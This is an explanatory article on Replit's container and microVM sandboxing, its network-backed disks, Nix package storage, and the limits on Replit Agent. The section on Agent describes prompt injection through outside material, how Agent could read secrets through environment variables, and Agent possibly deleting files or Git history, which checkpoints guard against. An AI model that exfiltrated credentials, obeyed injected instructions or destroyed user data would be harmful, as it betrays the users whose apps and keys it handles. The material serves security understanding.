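# Replit's Nix-based container infrastructure and the sandbox its agent works in

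## How does Replit isolate and store the code it runs?

Replit lets people write, run and publish software from a web browser. The code runs on computers that Replit rents, mostly in Google's data centers in the United States, according to Replit's *Information Security* page. Each project, called a Replit App (or a Repl in older posts), has its own files and settings and often a database. Replit supplies the programming languages and libraries through Nix, a package manager that builds software from a written description. Since 2024, users have also been able to have Replit Agent, an AI system, write and run code inside the app.

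Anyone can sign up for Replit, and even free accounts get a computer in the cloud. A physical machine for each account would cost far too much, so many strangers' programs share one. Some of those programs have bugs and a few are hostile, so a program might use up all the memory, try to read another user's files or try to take over the whole machine. In a post on how it organizes its servers, Replit said that it regularly ran tens of thousands of Repls at once, and described a Repl as "a Linux container with a filesystem". Replit has since rebuilt both the container and the filesystem, for different reasons.

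### Containers and the kernel they share

A container is a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of files, processes and the network, which Linux provides through a feature called namespaces. Inside the container, process numbers start at 1, and the processes have their own file tree and network addresses and cannot see what is outside. A related feature, control groups, limits how much memory and processor time the container can use.

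Each container shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, with every other container on that machine. Whenever a program opens a file or sends data over the network, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) puts the number of system calls at roughly 340, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them. An attacker who finds a usable bug in that code can get out of their container and reach everyone else's.

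The software that sets up containers can also fail. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, the standard program for starting containers. Runc left a file handle open when it passed control to the container, and code inside could use the handle to reach the host's files even though the container's namespaces were working correctly. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025.

One partial remedy is seccomp-bpf, a Linux feature that attaches a small filter program to a process. The kernel runs the filter at each system call and blocks the calls that the filter forbids. Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks 40 to 50 calls by default, including some of the most dangerous, such as those that load new code into the kernel. The remaining 300 or so still run in the shared kernel, so an attacker can still exploit a bug in something as ordinary as writing to a file.

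A microVM isolates a program further by running it in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's, and the program's system calls go to the microVM's kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, they need a flaw in the hypervisor (the part of the host that runs virtual machines) or in the program that imitates a disk and a network card for the guest. These contain far less code than a full kernel. Each sandbox needs extra memory and takes longer to start.

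Renting virtual machines from a cloud provider does not by itself provide this protection, because ordinary containers inside one virtual machine all share that machine's kernel, as Vercel, another hosting company, points out. For years, Replit's users shared kernels in this way.

### conman and the slow shutdown

Replit's original engine ran code in Docker containers, spread across virtual machines on Google's cloud. The system that managed them, which Replit's *Stay Connected* calls conman, routed each user's connection to the right container and made sure that a Repl never had two containers at once. Google's virtualization separated Replit from Google's other customers, but only the containers separated Replit users on the same virtual machine.

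To keep free accounts affordable, Replit bought its machines at the "spot rate", a large discount that a cloud provider offers on spare machines it can take back when somebody is willing to pay full price. When the provider took a machine back, Replit had 30 seconds to clear it and restart its users' containers elsewhere.

In the fall of 2020, some users could not open their Repls for up to a minute. Engineer Connor Brewster traced the fault in a post that Plushcap's *January 2021 Summaries* (2021) dates to January 31, 2021, and BestHub's *How Replit Cut REPL Startup Time from 2 Minutes to 15 Seconds* retells the investigation. Killing one container normally takes milliseconds. The engineers wrote a script that started 200 containers on the type of machine they used in production and then killed them all. Killing them took about 38 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per container, which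 exceeded the 30 seconds available.

Docker's logs showed that the delay came from releasing containers' network addresses. Docker released them after killing a container's processes, but it could do so for only one container at a time, so the others had to wait. Conman allowed each Repl only one container, so Replit kept a system-wide lock on every running Repl. When a machine disappeared before it had finished cleaning up, the lock remained even though the container no longer existed, and the user ran into it on the next attempt to connect.

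Replit fixed this by bypassing Docker. Each container has its own process list, and when the first process on that list dies, the kernel kills all the others. Replit's software therefore killed that process directly and skipped Docker's cleanup, which hardly mattered on a machine that was about to shut down. Machines then released their Repls within a few seconds. According to BestHub, connection errors fell from roughly 3% to below 0.5%, and the 99th-percentile startup time (the time that all but the slowest 1% of starts stay under) fell from about two minutes to fifteen seconds. Replit's own progress report from that period similarly says that 97% of connections succeeded in September and 99.5% did after the work, and that the 99th-percentile load time dropped from more than two minutes to between 10 and 15 seconds. The report covers ten weeks of repairs across the site, so the shutdown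 fix may not account for all of the improvement in the connection rate.

Users still lost whatever their programs held in memory each time Google reclaimed a machine. Replit later moved paying customers to regular machines, and their restarts fell from at least one an hour to one or two a day. Until 2021, a fault could spread through all of Replit's infrastructure. That year the company began splitting it into clusters, each with the machines and databases it needs to run Repls, so that most failures would stay inside one cluster.

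### The move to microVMs

These repairs did not change how Replit isolated customers from one another, which in April 2026 still relied partly on containers. Replit's *How we secure every layer of the vibe coding stack* (2026), an announcement on the social network X, introduced a security post by chief technology officer Luis Héctor Chávez. The post, Replit's *Defense in Depth*, described development sandboxes built from hardened Linux containers, with a transition to microVMs under way. Hardened containers still share a kernel, but they usually have a stricter system-call filter and fewer privileges, which makes that kernel harder to attack.

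*Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, Chávez and Jason Dellaluce, November 4, 2026) reports that Replit has finished rolling out a full rewrite of its sandbox engine. Work began in November 2025, Replit's own staff were using the new engine by February 2026, and the company then moved hundreds of millions of projects onto it. The engineers decided that starting from scratch would be easier than adapting the Docker-based system, and it let them experiment without putting the old system at risk. Replit says the migration lost no data. The whole account is the company's own description of its work.

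In the new design, each sandbox is a microVM with its own Linux kernel. Containers now separate processes within a single sandbox. KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux, separates the sandbox from the host and from other customers.

A program called the supervisor sets up each sandbox. It starts the microVM, configures its network, launches the containers inside and runs the servers that the user's browser connects to. Inside the microVM, a minimal program starts, stops and monitors the containers. It receives commands from the host over a direct channel that needs no network connection.

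Replit runs its virtual machines with Cloud Hypervisor, which shares some components with Firecracker, a better-known program for the same job. Firecracker's designers left out many features to give attackers as little code as possible to work with. Cloud Hypervisor supports more features, and Replit accepted that tradeoff because it needed to attach devices to virtual machines that were already running. It keeps a pool of microVMs running with no customer assigned, and when somebody opens an app, it attaches that person's disk to one of them, so the user does not have to wait for a virtual machine to boot.

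Stronger isolation between customers does not protect an app from the code inside it. A program in a perfectly sealed microVM can still delete the app's own files, and it can read any password it can access and send it to a stranger over the internet. shayon.dev calls this kind of isolation "only half the problem" and treats control over network traffic as the other half. Limiting what a program may do within its own sandbox requires separate rules about files, credentials and network access. Replit has some of these rules. In a post on safer AI-assisted coding, it announced operating-system restrictions on Agent to stop it from accidentally erasing key files.

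In its documentation, Replit promises "strong logical separation" between users and between organizations. That wording would fit the old containers as well as the new microVMs.

### The 1 GiB disk

A sandbox on a temporary machine also needs permanent storage for its files, since the machine may be gone in an hour. Until 2023, Replit copied all the files every time. Chávez wrote the Replit post explaining this method and its replacement.

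Each Repl used btrfs, a Linux filesystem (the software that arranges files on a disk) that Replit had picked in 2018. Btrfs could enforce a size limit and take snapshots, which are images of the disk at one moment. When a Repl started, the host machine set aside two virtual disks of 2 GiB each. One held the user's project, with a limit of 1 GiB, and the other was a "scratch" disk for everything else a program might write.

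The scratch disk served as the writable upper layer of an overlay filesystem for directories such as `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/nix`, where Nix keeps its packages. An overlay filesystem stacks a writable layer on top of a read-only one and presents the two as a single set of files. Programs read unchanged files from the lower layer. When a program changes one of these files, the system first copies it to the upper layer and leaves the original alone. Many containers can therefore use the same system files while each keeps its own changes.

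Once the disks were in place, the machine downloaded and unpacked the latest snapshot of the project, and the Repl was ready. Whenever any file changed, Replit took a snapshot of the entire project and sent it to permanent storage, so a one-character edit to a 900 MiB project meant packing up all 900 MiB. The engineers found that this process was using around half of their processor time.

Replit limited projects to 1 GiB because a larger one would have taken several minutes to unpack at every start and after every crash. Replit tried compression and kept thousands of formatted disks ready, but neither helped enough. AI projects and projects with many libraries needed far more than 1 GiB.

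### margarine

The engineers first tried a network filesystem, which stores files on a remote server and lets the Repl request them by name. Such a server has to handle permissions, folders and file metadata, and keep data consistent when many users write at the same time. Replit did not need that consistency between users, because a Repl runs in only one place at a time. So the engineers kept the filesystem on the same machine as the Repl and moved only the underlying disk off the machine.

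The resulting service, margarine, looks like an ordinary disk of numbered sectors to the Repl's machine. Btrfs runs on that disk as before, but its reads and writes go over the network.

When a Repl starts, its machine only has to open a connection to a margarine server, which takes about as long for a large project as for a small one. The machine then fetches data as programs request it. Margarine divides the disk into 16 MiB blocks, each stored as an object in Google Cloud Storage. When btrfs requests some sectors, margarine downloads the whole block that contains them and keeps it on a local disk. It then splits the block into 512 KiB pieces and serves the request from memory. Downloading more than the program requested usually helps, because filesystems tend to put related data close together. Many of Replit's starter projects fit in one or two blocks. With this system, Replit raised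 the storage limit from 1 GiB to more than 256 GiB.

Accessing the disk over a network introduced a new risk: a connection that broke halfway through a change could leave the disk in an inconsistent state. The engineers tested this by repeatedly cutting connections at random moments while programs were reading and writing, then reconnecting. The test corrupted filesystems within seconds.

The solution relies on btrfs being a copy-on-write filesystem. Instead of overwriting old data, btrfs writes the new version to a free part of the disk, along with new copies of the index entries that lead to it. It overwrites only the superblocks, a few small records at fixed places on the disk that point to the top of the index. Btrfs updates these last, so the old version of the disk stays complete until that update starts, and the new version is complete once all the superblocks have changed.

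Margarine receives only raw writes and has no information about files. But the superblocks are always in the same places and always 4 KiB long, and btrfs writes them in a recognizable order. When margarine detects that sequence, it treats it as a safe commit point and saves everything up to there to permanent storage. If the connection drops, margarine discards whatever arrived after the last commit point, so the user may lose the latest changes but gets back a working disk.

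After this change, the test no longer corrupted anything, except that creating or deleting btrfs snapshots while the connection dropped could still cause damage, according to a footnote in the post. The engineers never found out why, and did not pursue it further because they had already stopped using btrfs snapshots. In 2023, the editor still had no way to determine which version of a file had reached permanent storage, and Replit was upgrading its kernels partly to fix that.

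### Manifests, forks and disk history

Saving a large change to cloud storage takes time, and somebody might copy the project before the save finishes. Replit solved this by using copy-on-write a second time, for its own blocks. Each disk has a manifest, a list of the blocks that make up one version of it, and each block has a unique identifier. When a program changes a block, margarine gives the changed version a new identifier. At the next commit point, it copies the manifest, points the copy to the new blocks, and saves the new manifest and blocks. The old manifest and blocks stay unchanged, so anyone who reads a manifest gets a complete, consistent disk.

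Suppose an app has a full disk of 10 GiB. That is 10,240 MiB, or 640 blocks of 16 MiB, so the manifest has 640 entries. Another user forks the app, which means making an independent copy. Replit copies the list of 640 entries and none of the data, and the fork is ready at once. Then the new owner makes a small edit that falls inside a single block. Margarine saves one new block, and the fork's manifest now points to it. The other 639 entries in the two manifests still lead to the same stored blocks. The two disks together take up 641 blocks, where full copies would have needed 1,280. (A real edit usually touches a few more blocks, because btrfs also rewrites parts of its index and the superblocks.)

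Replit uses the same technique when somebody visits another person's Repl, giving the visitor a read-only fork. Old manifests also preserve each disk's history, since each one describes the disk exactly as it was at that commit. Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, explain how Replit later used these disk versions to let users undo Agent's work.

Replit doesn't keep every version, because that would take up too much space. It uses logarithmically spaced snapshots, which leave recent versions close together and older ones further and further apart. A cleanup program also deletes blocks that are no longer in use. It reads all the manifests, lists every block they use and deletes the rest, except for blocks that belong to manifests created while it was reading. If the owner in the example deleted the original app and its history, the cleanup would remove one block, because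 the fork still uses the other 639.

Large blocks are inefficient for small, scattered reads and writes. Freedman (2025), in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, points out that changing 4 KB of data can force margarine to write a whole 16 MB block to cloud storage, about 4,000 times as much. Reading a block that is not in margarine's cache takes tens of milliseconds or more. Freedman works for Tiger Data, which sells a competing system built on 4 KB blocks, but the 4,000-fold figure follows directly from Replit's published design. The inefficiency is small for program files, which change rarely and sit close together. It is greater for a large, busy database that constantly reads and writes scattered data, and Replit now keeps its users' development databases on these disks too.

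## What does Nix do in a Replit environment?

Replit uses Nix to supply software that thousands of apps need in the same form, such as compilers, language runtimes and system libraries. This software is on a disk that many apps share, while Margarine stores the files that belong to a single app.

### One image for every language

Before Nix, Repls ran on a single Docker image called Polygott, a copy of an operating system with its programs already installed. Users could not add system software themselves, so Replit kept adding packages to the image. In its 2021 announcement of Nix support, Replit called the image "a huge burden to maintain", because each new package created a new way for things to break.

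The Polygott image grew to 15 GB, and thousands of virtual machines had to download every new version. In a post explaining why it had donated $25,000 to the foundation behind Nix, Replit said that any change to the image could break any Repl. The engineers therefore changed it only when they had to, and some languages became far out of date.

With Nix, each project has its own list of software, and two projects on the same machine can use different versions of the same program. Replit first offered this as a special kind of project, then moved all new projects to Nix in early 2022. Some older projects stayed on Polygott, and Replit promised to migrate them eventually.

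### From a list of names to a working compiler

The list is in a file called `replit.nix`. Users can edit it by hand, though a Replit rule bars Agent from doing so. In a 2023 post, Replit gave the version for a C++ project:

```nix
{ pkgs }: {
  deps = [
    pkgs.clang_12
    pkgs.ccls
    pkgs.gdb
    pkgs.gnumake
  ];
}
```

Here `pkgs` refers to Nixpkgs, a public collection of tens of thousands of package descriptions. The four names refer to a compiler, a program that analyzes the code for the editor, a debugger and a build tool. The file lists the software that should be present and contains no installation commands.

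When somebody changes the file, Replit does roughly what the `nix-shell` command does on a personal computer. Nix first evaluates the file to find the packages it names and their dependencies. It then writes a detailed build plan, called a derivation, to the Nix store at `/nix/store`. In Replit's example, the plan is at `/nix/store/ni73…-nix-shell.drv`, with the hash shortened.

Nix then carries out the plan and writes the result, a script, to a second path, `/nix/store/ylhz…-nix-shell`. The script sets environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. The most important is `PATH`, the list of directories in which the system looks for programs. In the example, it lists directories for clang 12.0.1, glibc 2.37 (the basic C library) and coreutils 9.1 (a set of standard Linux commands). The user didn't ask for glibc or coreutils; Nix added them when it put the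 environment together. Nix also records the new path in a small database so that it can later check what it has already built.

The code in each path is a hash, a short fingerprint that Nix computes from the package's source code and the hashes of all the packages it depends on. If a bug fix changes one line of glibc, the hash of glibc changes, and so does the hash of clang, which depends on it. Both new versions get new paths beside the old ones, so a project can keep using the old clang. Because no two versions share a path, Replit can put all of them on one disk.

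### Packages without a download

On an ordinary computer, Nix downloads or builds each package the first time someone requests it, which can take many minutes. Replit does this work once for all its users. In 2021 it built a store of more than 30,000 packages and mounted it in every Repl as a shared 1 TB disk image. By 2023, the store held almost a million packages, on a disk of about 16 TB attached to each machine that ran Repls. That is far more than the number of package names in Nixpkgs, presumably because each version of a package has its own entry. The store didn't count against users' storage limits.

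The shared disk was the read-only layer beneath each Repl's scratch disk, so a package that a user added to `replit.nix` was already there.

A package on the disk still has to be in `PATH` before a user can run it by name. At first, Replit ran Nix at every start to work out environment variables such as `PATH`, and users waited several seconds, sometimes tens of seconds, while the message "Loading Nix environment..." was displayed. The result was nearly always the same as last time, so Replit now saves the variables to a file in the project and reads them back at the next start instead of running Nix, according to its post on faster startup. If a saved variable points to a store path that no longer exists, Replit discards the saved values and rebuilds the environment.

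This shortcut works only if the shared disk keeps the packages that old projects refer to. Replit had also promised that existing projects would keep using the exact packages they were built with. So each update added new versions to the disk, and it was hard to remove anything.

### How Tvix shrank the disk

Fuentes reports in *Using Tvix Store to Reduce Nix Storage Costs by 90%* that the disk eventually reached 20 TB. To shrink the disk without breaking old projects, Replit used the package storage module from Tvix, a new, modular implementation of Nix.

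A Nix store contains a lot of duplicate data. After the one-line fix to glibc, Nix rebuilds clang and stores the result under a new path, even though many of its files may be identical to those in the old version. A standard store keeps both copies unless someone runs a separate command to merge them. Tvix instead identifies data by a hash of its contents and stores each distinct piece once. It can also split a large file into pieces, so two versions that differ in a few places share the rest. Programs still find each package at its usual path.

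Margarine's forks share only the blocks they inherited, whereas Tvix also recognizes identical data in packages that somebody built years apart.

Replit reports a 90% cost saving. If cost is proportional to the space used, the 20 TB of packages now take up about 2 TB.

### Why builds disappeared between sessions

A user who needed a package that was not on the shared disk could build it with Nix inside the Repl. The result had to fit on the scratch disk, which Replit discarded at the end of the session, so the user had to build it again the next time. To make a package available permanently, somebody had to add it to `nixpkgs-replit`, Replit's own additions to Nixpkgs, and wait for Replit to rebuild and distribute the shared disks.

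Replit could not simply save the scratch disk, because a saved copy of Nix's database would hide later updates to the shared one. Suppose a user builds a package on Monday, and Nix records it in its database. The database is a single file on the shared disk, so the overlay filesystem copies the whole file to the writable layer and changes the copy. On Tuesday, Replit adds a new compiler to the shared disk and records it in the shared database. If the user's layer from Monday were still in place, Nix would read the old copy and find no record of the compiler, even though the compiler's files were there.

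In 2023 Replit hired two software consultancies, Obsidian Systems and Tweag, to help it change Nix itself. Their design, the layered store, uses the overlay filesystem only for package files and keeps separate databases for the shared disk and the user's layer. When Nix needs a package, it checks the shared database first. If the package is there, Nix adds a row to the user's database and skips the build, since the files are already visible. Otherwise, it builds the package in the user's layer. Replit can save that layer and still add packages to the shared disk.

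One aim was to support flakes, a newer format for Nix projects that records the exact version of every input. Replit wanted users to be able to write a flake once and get the same environment on Replit, their own computers and other platforms. When ryantm presented the plan on the Nix community's forum in *Super Colliding Nix Stores*, other developers proposed uses outside Replit, such as a cache for automated builds that run in Docker images.

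### What Replit put into use

The layered store became part of Nix as the Local Overlay Store, which the Nix 2.35 reference manual still labels experimental. Replit uses it in production to manage its Nix caching, together with a new design for the shared disk based on Tvix, according to the abstract of *Tvix store in production*, a March 2025 talk at SCALE, a Linux conference in California.

It is less clear whether users got the benefit Replit had advertised. The abstract is about caching, and Replit's current documentation on configuration and dependencies does not guarantee that a Nix build made inside an app will persist until the next session. The talk also came before Replit rewrote its sandbox engine, so how each app accesses the disk may have changed since.

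There is little evidence for the claim, made in some accounts from 2026, that Replit has adopted Determinate Nix, a version of Nix from the company Determinate Systems. In August 2026, Determinate Systems' *Changelog* announced that people who develop on Replit can log in to FlakeHub, the company's service for sharing flakes, with an identity that Replit provides, instead of copying a long-lived, password-like token into the app. The feature lets developers use Determinate Nix on Replit if they choose to, but it does not show that Replit runs it for everyone.

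`replit.nix` has changed little. In its 2026 documentation, Replit still tells users to list packages there with the prefix `pkgs.`, much as in the C++ example, although the editor now hides the file by default. Most users have little reason to open it, because Replit has a search tool for system packages and can automatically add the system software that hundreds of Python packages need. A second file, `.replit`, contains the command that starts the app and selects "modules", which bundle a programming language with its tools.

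### What reproducibility covers

Replit has defined reproducibility to mean that a project that works today should also work the next time somebody runs it. Nix comes close to this for system software. The name `pkgs.gdb` in `replit.nix` does not specify a version, but `.replit` names a Nix channel, which is a particular release of Nixpkgs. Together, the two files determine which debugger the app gets, and a fork copies both. However, an app that stays on the May 2023 channel used in Replit's documentation example also keeps any security holes found in its packages since then.

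Replit's *Dependency Management* documentation reserves Nix for system-level software. Most of the libraries in a typical app come through each language's own package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, or poetry or pip for Python. These download from public registries (npm's own and Python's PyPI), where almost anybody can publish. By default, Replit also checks the code for missing libraries whenever a user presses Run, and installs the latest version of each. If a programmer adds `import flask` to an app, Replit installs whichever version of Flask is the latest that day. A lock file, which records the versions chosen, can then keep them fixed.

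Nix, like a microVM, does not stop a program from deleting the app's files or emptying its database. Rebuilding the environment would restore the same Python interpreter and C library, but not the lost data, because `replit.nix` describes only the software.

A matching hash shows that a package's inputs are the same as before, but those inputs can still be malicious. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages, including @ctrl/tinycolor. Its script ran during installation, stole the developer's GitHub and npm credentials, and used them to infect more packages. Feng and Fuentes write that Replit responded by blocking every development environment from reaching the address where the program sent stolen credentials. This protects users only from versions of the attack that use that address.

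### Screening packages before they install

Replit has since added a more general defense. According to Replit's *Package Firewall* documentation, when a user or Agent runs a command such as `npm install`, a network filter first checks the package against a list maintained by Socket, a company that looks for malicious software in public registries. If Socket has flagged the package, the filter blocks the download before any of the package's code reaches the app. The user and Agent both see the reason, and Agent can suggest an alternative. The firewall is on for everyone and has no user settings.

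Malware in a package can run as soon as the package is installed, so a scan at publishing, when many tools check, would come too late to stop it from stealing credentials.

Some of the threats are specific to AI-written code. A language model may recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for an agent to install it. Replit calls this "slopsquatting". A model may also choose a package version with a serious flaw that was discovered after the model's training data was collected. The firewall blocks some of these versions too, even when the package is legitimate.

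Replit's *Package Firewall* announcement reports about 8,000 blocked packages a day. This figure is hard to interpret as a count of attacks because it may include legitimate packages with known flaws and repeated attempts to install the same package. Replit has not said how many harmful packages get through. A newly published malicious package can pass until Socket flags it.

The documented coverage also omits poetry, which new Python apps on Replit use by default. Replit lists npm, yarn and pnpm for JavaScript, pip for Python, and Go's module system. Poetry normally downloads from the same registry as pip, so a network filter may well cover it, but Replit does not document this.

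## What can Replit Agent read, change and publish?

Replit Agent is a language model connected to tools that edit files, run commands and contact other services. It works in the same sandbox as the app it is building, alongside the app's files, data and credentials. Replit protects some of these with technical blocks and others by requiring the user's approval. A few are protected only by Agent's instructions, which it usually follows.

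Under the shared responsibility model in Replit's documentation, Replit is responsible for generating the code, and the user for checking that it is correct, secure and properly licensed. The user also has to approve what Replit calls sensitive actions, which are publishing, outbound calls and changes to secrets.

### Project files

Agent can read and change almost everything in an app's folder. The known exceptions are `.replit` and `replit.nix`, which determine how the app starts and which system software it has. A bad edit to either one can stop the app from starting.

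Some users ran into this block before Replit announced it in 2025. In the forum thread *Agent cannot edit .replit file however Assistant can*, one quoted an error from Agent's editing tool: "You are forbidden from editing the .replit or replit.nix files." Assistant, another of Replit's AI tools, could still edit `.replit` in the same app, so the difference looked like a bug. A reply, apparently from someone at Replit, said it was a safety measure.

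According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, Replit restricted Agent at the operating-system level. Agent can also change files with shell commands, which a check inside the editing tool would not cover. An operating-system rule can cover every program that Agent starts.

It is uncertain whether the block still holds. *Replit Agent Security Risks*, a 2026 assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes `.replit` as a file that the user must write. But Adversa worked from published documents and did not test Agent, and Replit has replaced its whole sandbox engine since 2025.

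### The shell and packages

Agent has the fewest limits in the shell, where it runs commands. Users can approve a plan before work starts, but Adversa AI notes that Agent then runs commands, deletes files and changes the development database without asking about each step. The sandbox boundary is the only firm limit. Abdulhussein and two colleagues write that the sandbox is a general-purpose Linux machine that can even start its own virtual machines. Agent can therefore do roughly what a developer could do on a rented server.

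Package downloads still have to pass the Package Firewall. Replit also scans an app's existing packages for newly discovered flaws, and Auto-Protect can have Agent prepare the fix.

### Secrets

An app that takes payments or sends email needs a credential for the outside service, usually a long string called an API key. The user enters it in Replit's Secrets tool under a name such as `MY_SECRET`. Replit encrypts the stored copy and gives the value to the app as an environment variable. Python code can read it with `os.getenv("MY_SECRET")`, as shown in Replit's *Secrets* documentation. The code contains only the name, so the user can share the code without revealing the key.

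Replit tells users that Agent does not need credentials in plaintext. To connect an app to a payment service, Agent only has to write the name of the variable that holds the key. Replit gives this as a reason not to paste keys into the chat, where they would become part of the conversation.

But Agent can probably read the values anyway, because encryption protects the stored copy and a running program receives the unencrypted value. Replit acknowledges in its current documentation that organization members without the Owner role cannot view a secret's value in the tool but can get it by printing the environment variables. The command `printenv` lists all the variables, and Agent can run shell commands too. Adversa AI also concludes that secrets are readable inside the container.

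In the forum thread *Scoping and securing secrets for workflows or workspace bootstrapping*, a new user wanted to close this gap. A setup script would need a credential once, to download a copy of a database, and the user wanted neither Agent nor the running app to have it after that. The user could find no way to do this on Replit and asked whether it was impossible.

Replit's April 2026 security post lists "transparent secret proxying" among the company's protections. In a typical design of this kind, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and a service outside it inserts the real credential as each request leaves. Agent could then use a key without being able to read it. It is unclear which credentials Replit handles this way, but it cannot be all of them, since printing the environment still reveals ordinary secrets. Abdulhussein and colleagues also mention "token proxies", but for agents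 that Replit's own staff use on company systems.

Replit Agent needs the user's approval to change ordinary secrets, but no documented barrier prevents it from reading them. Users control which credentials are present, and a secret saved at the account level reaches an app only after the user links it.

### The network

Agent needs the internet to download packages and test apps that use outside services. Under the shared responsibility model, the user is responsible for approving "outbound calls", in addition to the Package Firewall's checks, but Replit does not define the term there. It can hardly include every connection, because installing a package requires one. Adversa AI found no documented system-level control that would stop private data from leaving during development.

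Companies can set firmer limits on access to their own networks. *Securely connect Replit to your private network* (Cuoci, 2026) introduced a feature called Tunnels. A customer's IT department runs a small program that opens an encrypted connection from inside its network to Replit. IT then chooses which internal services each workspace can reach, and each service's own permissions determine what Replit can read or change. These limits do not depend on Agent following instructions, but they apply only to the private network and do not change Agent's access to the public internet.

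### Connected services

Agent can act outside the sandbox through connectors, which are integrations that Replit maintains. It can read and write in services such as Google Drive and Google Sheets, and Replit says that it can retrieve data, create records and send messages directly from the chat. The uses that Replit suggests in its documentation include sending emails from the user's Gmail account, phoning a list of sales prospects to book demonstrations, and setting up an advertising campaign on TikTok.

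The user has to sign in to each service once. Replit keeps the connection on the user's account and makes it available in all of that user's apps, so a document store connected for one app is also connected for the next. On paid plans, administrators can restrict and track connectors centrally.

The firmest limit on what Agent can do through a connection is the permission the outside service grants. If that permission is read-only, Agent cannot change anything in the service, regardless of its instructions. If Agent has write access, the remaining safeguard is the user's approval, and Replit does not specify in its model whether a message sent through a connector counts as an outbound call.

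Users can also add outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to software. Replit vets the tools it supplies. According to Adversa AI, Replit also scans the descriptions of other MCP tools and blocks suspicious ones, but users are responsible for checking any tool they install.

### Publishing

Agent can prepare an app for release and propose publishing it, but the user has to approve. Replit asks users to treat this as "a real review, not a click-through". It does not explain how the approval works internally, so Agent may be technically unable to publish without it or may only be instructed to ask. A technical block would still work if Agent malfunctioned.

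Before publishing, users can have a Security Agent check the code and its packages for flaws. A setting can also block the release of apps with critical vulnerabilities. These checks help most with known kinds of mistakes. They are less likely to detect that an app shows one customer another customer's orders, because a scanner may lack information about who is allowed to see what. Replit leaves such access rules to the user.

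A published app has its own settings. Replit lists production secrets in the publishing settings, and users can set ordinary configuration values, such as how much detail the app logs, differently for testing and for the live app. Replit also sets the variable `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT` to `1` in published apps, so that code can check whether it is running in one. Static sites get no secrets, because Replit sends their files to visitors' browsers and any key in them would be public.

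Suppose a shop uses a payment company that issues a test key and a live key. The owner puts the test key in the workspace and the live key in the production secrets. If Agent prints the workspace's environment variables, it sees only the test key, which cannot charge anybody. But Agent also writes the shop's code, which runs with the live key once the owner approves a release. If that code writes the live key to a log by mistake, keeping the keys separate does not prevent the leak.

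A published app can keep running the version of its language software it was published with. *Security vulnerabilities across the internet* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Replit's response to several flaws disclosed that October. One was that eMudhra, which issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, had used guessable keys. Replit removed eMudhra from its list of trusted issuers and itself applied the change to 95% of published apps. Another flaw, in the JavaScript runtime Node.js, could let attackers run their own code. Replit blocked attacks that arrived as web requests, but owners had to republish to get the repaired runtime. Until they did, an attack could still arrive in a response from another service the app had contacted.

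### Malicious instructions

Agent also reads text that doesn't come from its user, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system will process, such as a web page, a document or a reply from a connected service. A language model receives this material and the user's request together as text, and may follow the hidden instructions instead of the request. Replit says it has added protections but "does not guarantee prevention". It tells users not to give Agent untrusted content without cleaning it first, which is hard to do for an agent that reads email, since anybody can send it a message.

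Adversa AI argues that the danger comes from Agent's combined ability to read outside material, access private data and send information out of the sandbox. An attacker who controls the outside material could use the other two abilities to steal data. Removing any one of the three would prevent this attack. Adversa's recommendations include making connectors read-only where possible, keeping sensitive projects in separate workspaces and restricting outbound traffic.

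This argument is more useful than Adversa's scores. Adversa gives Agent a score of 4.8 out of 10 for exposure to attack, 5.88 out of 10 for the damage an attacker could do and 6 out of 15 for its defenses. It based these scores mostly on Replit's own documents, news coverage and past incidents, including a flaw from 2022 that Replit has fixed. It also cites a study in which up to 84% of prompt injections succeeded, but that study tested two other coding tools, Copilot and Cursor.

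Parts of the assessment are also out of date. Adversa describes the older hardened containers, not the microVMs. It found no way for Agent to work on a schedule, but Replit now offers Routines, which repeat a task at set times and report back in the chat. With a Routine, Agent may read new outside material when nobody is watching.

### Checkpoints

Since Agent can change most files without asking, Replit also relies on being able to undo its work. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Agent automatically saves a checkpoint of the app when it finishes a feature, reaches a milestone or is about to try repairing a serious error. Each checkpoint includes the files, installed packages, settings, database and conversation with Agent, and the user can return to it with one click.

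Each checkpoint also creates a commit in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. A commit records the state of the files and links to the previous commit, forming a history. Git normally keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the project or rewrites its history can destroy the record of earlier versions.

In their post on Replit's snapshot engine, Brewster and Chávez describe two safeguards that preserve earlier commits if Agent wipes the project folder and its Git history. Replit keeps a copy of the history on a separate volume from the project. It also sends commits to an append-only remote, a copy of the repository on another server that accepts new commits but does not let anyone remove or replace old ones.

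A rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint, including good ones. Users who go back too far can roll forward. If they make new changes first, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the history. Rolling back also returns the conversation to its earlier state, so a user may need to explain again what went wrong.

By default, a rollback does not change the database. Users can choose to include the development database, while the production database has a separate restoration process. A checkpoint also cannot reverse anything that happened outside Replit, such as sending an email. If a key has leaked, the user still has to cancel it and get a new one.

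### Parallel attempts

Because copying a disk this way takes few resources, several agents can attempt the same task at once. Brewster and Chávez describe giving each agent its own fork of the app. Replit could then keep the best result and discard the other forks.

This can help because a language model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Brewster and Chávez cite earlier reports of the success rate increasing from 72% to 80%, but these figures don't come from a trial of Replit's forks.

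The increase depends on choosing the better result. If each attempt had an independent 72% chance of success, two attempts would both fail only about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28), so someone who always chose correctly would succeed about 92% of the time. The reported gain is much smaller, probably because the same model tends to fail on the same problems and because it is often hard to tell which result is best.

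In its October 2026 documentation, Replit describes a task system in which Agent works on several tasks in the background, and the user reviews each result before applying it to the main version. The system is mainly for building different features at the same time. Replit Design, a tool for planning how an app looks, comes closer to making parallel attempts at the same task, because it can generate several versions of a screen and the user picks one to build.

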